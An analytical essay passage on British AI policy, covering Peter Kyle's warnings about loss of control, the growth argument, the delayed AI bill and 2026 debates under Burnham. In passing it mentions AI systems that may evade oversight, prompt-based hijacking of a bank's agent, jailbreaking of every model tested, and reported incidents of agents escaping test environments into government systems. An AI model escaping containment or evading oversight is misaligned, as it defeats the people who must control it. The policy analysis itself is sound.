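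The security services later used the word in the broad sense too. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, listed autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats, in remarks quoted by the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

The objection is stronger for bias, which did leave the institute's official remit, though in practice the institute has not kept strictly to that remit. Since the renaming it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and why models flatter their users, and none of these topics is obviously about weapons or crime.

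### Burnham's warning in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, twenty-one months after Munich, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave MPs a warning that goes further than Kyle's in most respects. He read parts of a letter from the institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

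Kyle had said only that losing control of AI would be terrible. Burnham said it could happen if nothing changed, because AI that improved itself without people might do so faster than anyone could check. Burnham also relied on the institute's judgement about control, which Kyle did not have in 2025.

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham also wants human control "at every level" of AI development and hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. A compact would also need the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

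The misuse Kyle described at the start of his speech has also affected the government. Days before Burnham gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026), a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of the activity showed that the attackers had used AI tools, though there was no evidence that they had taken personal data. He also said November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

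Burnham described the outcome in milder terms than Kyle did. He and the institute spoke of "significant" harm, and he said he did not want to be alarmist. Kyle chose the stronger word when he had much less evidence that people might lose control.

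## How he combined warnings about AI with a case for growth

In the Munich speech where he warned of catastrophe, Kyle also promised companies that testing would not keep their products off the market. He saw no conflict between the two, because he thought security would help AI to spread and so help the economy to grow. He made the argument in pieces between December 2024 and September 2025, and it has four steps:

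1. AI makes the country richer only if people use it. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s speech at CityWeek 2025*, told a financial audience that until companies adopt AI, "that growth only exists in theory".
2. People adopt a technology only if they trust it. When the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins raised public confidence in January 2025, Kyle replied that people who do not feel safe "will not explore confidently" what AI offers, according to Hansard (2025).
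3. Trust has to rest on real safety. He promised Collins that the government would have safety "assured from the outset".
4. Testing AI for dangers therefore helps growth. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, even presented the checking of AI products as an industry in its own right. He announced an £11 million fund for it and said it could be worth up to £18.8 billion.

The argument works well for misuse. Suppose a bank is considering letting an AI agent read customers' emails and make payments. The bank will want to know whether a fraudster could take over the agent with a cleverly worded message, because the bank would lose money. If testers find the weakness and the developer fixes it before release, the bank is safer and more likely to buy the agent.

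In December 2024 Kyle told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments can lose the argument with the public even when they have solid science on their side, as had happened with genetically modified crops. He was talking about the national data library, but the point applies to AI too, and GM crops are his best historical example to support his claim that distrust can keep a technology out of use. The example also suggests that good test results are not enough, since people have to see and believe them. Kyle said in Munich that Britain could not discuss the institute's findings publicly.

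Businesses' comments to him don't support the argument much either. At CityWeek he said firms most often mentioned two barriers to adoption, a lack of skills and complicated regulation. He added that about three-quarters of financial firms already used AI, and they had adopted it while the institute was finding that it could get past the safeguards of every model it tested. Distrust probably matters more among the public than among business leaders.

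### Dangers that customers cannot see

The argument is weakest for the danger that Kyle called catastrophic. A company choosing an AI model considers whether it does the job, what it costs and whether it will leak the company's data. If there is a small chance that a more advanced model will escape human control, customers cannot detect that chance by using the product, and the harm would fall on everybody, including people who never bought it. A developer that spends an extra six months reducing the risk gets little reward and may lose business to a faster rival. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The usual remedies are taxes, legal liability and regulation, because even complete trust between buyers and sellers can leave the problem unsolved.

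Protection against loss of control may also require companies to slow down, because a safety check can't stop the release of a dangerous product if it can never delay one. Kyle accepted something like this when he discussed social media algorithms. He complained to the Commons committee that everything on the table in front of him, down to the bottles and pens, had to be proven safe before release, while online products did not. If he had applied the same principle to frontier AI, developers would have had to prove a model safe before releasing it, which is much more than the AI bill he described would have required.

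### What he told different audiences

Kyle emphasised growth before he went to Munich. In a January 2025 interview with the Observer, he presented the government's approach as a "course correction" after Rishi Sunak's focus on safety. He was changing priorities rather than rejecting Sunak's work. A month earlier, he had told MPs that Sunak "did our country good" by setting up the institute.

He made the same argument on 13 January, when he presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Commons. He said Britain had led on AI safety and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities. Besides the twentyfold increase in computing power, the plan would speed up data centre construction in "AI growth zones" and create a team to support British companies at the frontier. He told MPs that AI firms had committed £14 billion that week.

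Several MPs asked about safety. Warinder Juss, a Labour backbencher, asked what specific steps Kyle would take to make AI "safe in every possible way". Kyle praised the institute briefly, then talked about data protection and about publishing the algorithms that government departments use. He never mentioned AGI during the debate. He also didn't mention the AI bill he had promised two months earlier, although the question gave him an obvious opportunity to do so.

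After his Munich speech, Kyle returned to making the case for growth. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at London Tech Week 2025*, Kyle (2025) warned that countries which become "preoccupied with avoiding risk" end up resisting innovation. He was mostly talking about reforming the state, although the warning, taken alone, sounds like a reply to his own Munich speech. His example was the government's chatbot, which had started speaking French in early trials, and he asked how many people would rather he had stopped there. That is a fair point about chatbots, but he ended by inviting companies to "train new AI models" in Britain and said nothing about what the most powerful of those models might do.

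Two less prominent speeches from that summer follow the same pattern. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at Giant Ideas*, Kyle (2025) talked about "opportunity and security for all", but he mainly meant economic security, in the form of decent jobs in places that had lost their industries. At CityWeek he said that governments and businesses could "dip a toe in" with earlier technologies, but "this time, we need to jump".

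At Mansion House in September, two days before he left the department, he praised Britain for avoiding over-regulation and told regulators to get products to market quickly "without sacrificing safety". He also cited the steady growth in the computing power used to train leading AI systems. That growth is among the better reasons for expecting AGI soon, but Kyle used it only to argue that Britain needed its own AI industry.

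He did not mention AGI in the published text of any of these four speeches. He was still interested in the subject that summer, since the podcast host attributed the 2029 forecast to him in July. The most likely explanation is that he fitted his message to his audience, as most ministers do. But he didn't raise the danger with the investors and developers at London Tech Week, who were at least as well placed as the diplomats in Munich to do something about it.

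### The AI bill from pledge to delay

The AI bill is a better test of how seriously Kyle took his warnings than the balance between risk and growth in his speeches, because a law would have required him to give something up.

Kyle made the pledge in February 2024, while in opposition, telling the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Labour would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory one and require AI companies to release their safety test data to the government. In its manifesto that June, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November, as science secretary, he said the law would come within the next year.

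By December 2024 he was describing a modest bill. He told the Commons committee that he was "merely" putting existing commitments on a statutory footing, and he repeatedly assured any companies listening that he would not change the level of regulation. His department later corrected the transcript to clarify that these commitments were the promises companies had made at the AI safety summits. He said moving the institute out of his department would stop any minister, "including me", from playing games with it. He did not want a broad law that tried to list every possible use of AI, because he thought it would get the country "bogged down" in over-regulation.

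Ministers then postponed the bill repeatedly during 2025. According to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, Kyle said this was because he wanted a more comprehensive package. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told the committee months earlier, in December, when he defended a narrow bill by arguing that a broad one would get stuck.

Two other explanations are more convincing. Transformer reported a suggestion that Kyle wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration, which objects to foreign regulation of American technology companies. The timing fits, since the bill began to slip as Trump returned to office, and almost all of the companies it would have covered were American. The other explanation is copyright. Musicians, writers and their allies in Parliament had fought the government over AI companies' use of their work, and the dispute delayed a separate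 data bill until June 2025. Any AI bill would have given them another chance to press their case. Kyle's comprehensive package may have been a sincere attempt to settle that dispute, but it also made the rules on frontier models wait for an agreement on copyright.

When Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, there was still no bill. The industry expected the government to start a consultation within weeks.

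### Whether the delay contradicted his warning

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, were among those who said that it did. The case is that if AGI might arrive by 2029 and losing control of it would be catastrophic, a government cannot safely spend one of its four years waiting. Voluntary testing is also most likely to fail when it matters most, because a company about to overtake its rivals with a dangerous model has the strongest reason to skip the test. This objection doesn't depend on Miotti's views about a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), though ControlAI campaigns for one and he would probably have found Kyle's bill too weak even if it had arrived on time.

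Kyle's defenders could point out that voluntary testing was working, and that a new law could have made willing partners reluctant for little immediate gain.

They could also say that AI changes too fast for statute. For example, the European Union set a threshold for training computation, but developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but it hardly applies to Kyle's bill, which would have let the institute choose its own tests and update them as often as it liked.

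The last defence is about influence. Kyle told MPs in January 2025 that a few frontier companies would have outsized power over the world and that Britain had a "narrow window" to secure a stake. At Mansion House he compared the position to the Soviet Union's attempt to catch up in microchips. Soviet officials built a new city outside Moscow and ordered its engineers to copy an American chip exactly, but the Americans improved their designs faster than the engineers could copy them. A country without its own AI industry, Kyle said, will "always be beholden to others". The argument has some merit, since a government with no frontier companies in its country has little say in how such companies behave. However, Britain's influence over frontier AI in 2025 came largely from the institute, which the bill would have strengthened.

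Kyle gave an assurance that the bill would leave the level of regulation unchanged. If that was true, the bill could hardly have driven away much investment, which weakens the case for delay. It would also mean the delay did limited harm, because companies were already doing most of what the law would have required. The main losses were the power to compel a company that refused to cooperate and the institute's independence.

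The failure to make the institute independent is the harder of the two to excuse. Kyle could have introduced a short bill that moved it out of his department and demanded nothing of any company. American firms would have had little reason to object, and the move had nothing to do with copyright. So the critics were right about the bill Kyle had described, but they are less clearly right if they wanted him to pass a much tougher one, because Britain might then have lost its access to the models.

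### The law in late 2026

Kyle's successors have not introduced the bill either, and pressure for one has come mainly from Parliament. On 8 September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of Sobel. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and they also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that American legislators have proposed a ban similar to Sobel's.

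The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills almost never pass without government support. His bill is more useful for showing how many politicians now want a ban.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called for a course between "boomerism" and "doomerism" in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), though as the headline shows, he thought Westminster leaned too far towards doom. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (12 October 2026), he said "we will legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a law. He argued that expertise matters as much as statute. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until it created an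 inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors.

The comparison is good, but it supports the opposite conclusion. The 1833 inspectors were effective partly because the law let them enter a mill without the owner's consent. The AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts but no equivalent power.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the government had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Kyle asked for this bill in his first days in office. If the clause passes in that form, it could do some of what the AI bill he never introduced was meant to do.

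The government was struggling that month to agree on how strict AI rules should be and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made Kyle's argument about trust and drew a stronger conclusion from it. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), said that AI will not spread through the economy "if AI is not trusted", and that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and got into government systems had damaged trust. The report identified gaps in British law, including on access to models, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development.

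The government's approach is to seek an international agreement first and consider a dedicated British law afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*), although the head of MI6 had just called for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds was speaking on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, where Kyle had pledged a statutory code almost three years earlier.

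Reynolds worried mainly that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union's experience partly supports Byrne. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice in 2025 rather than leave, but Britain is a much smaller market. Constantin also noted reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Kyle had presented voluntary testing as a step towards compulsory testing. If the officials are right, the voluntary system has made compulsory testing harder to introduce, because the companies can respond to a law by withdrawing the access the institute depends on.
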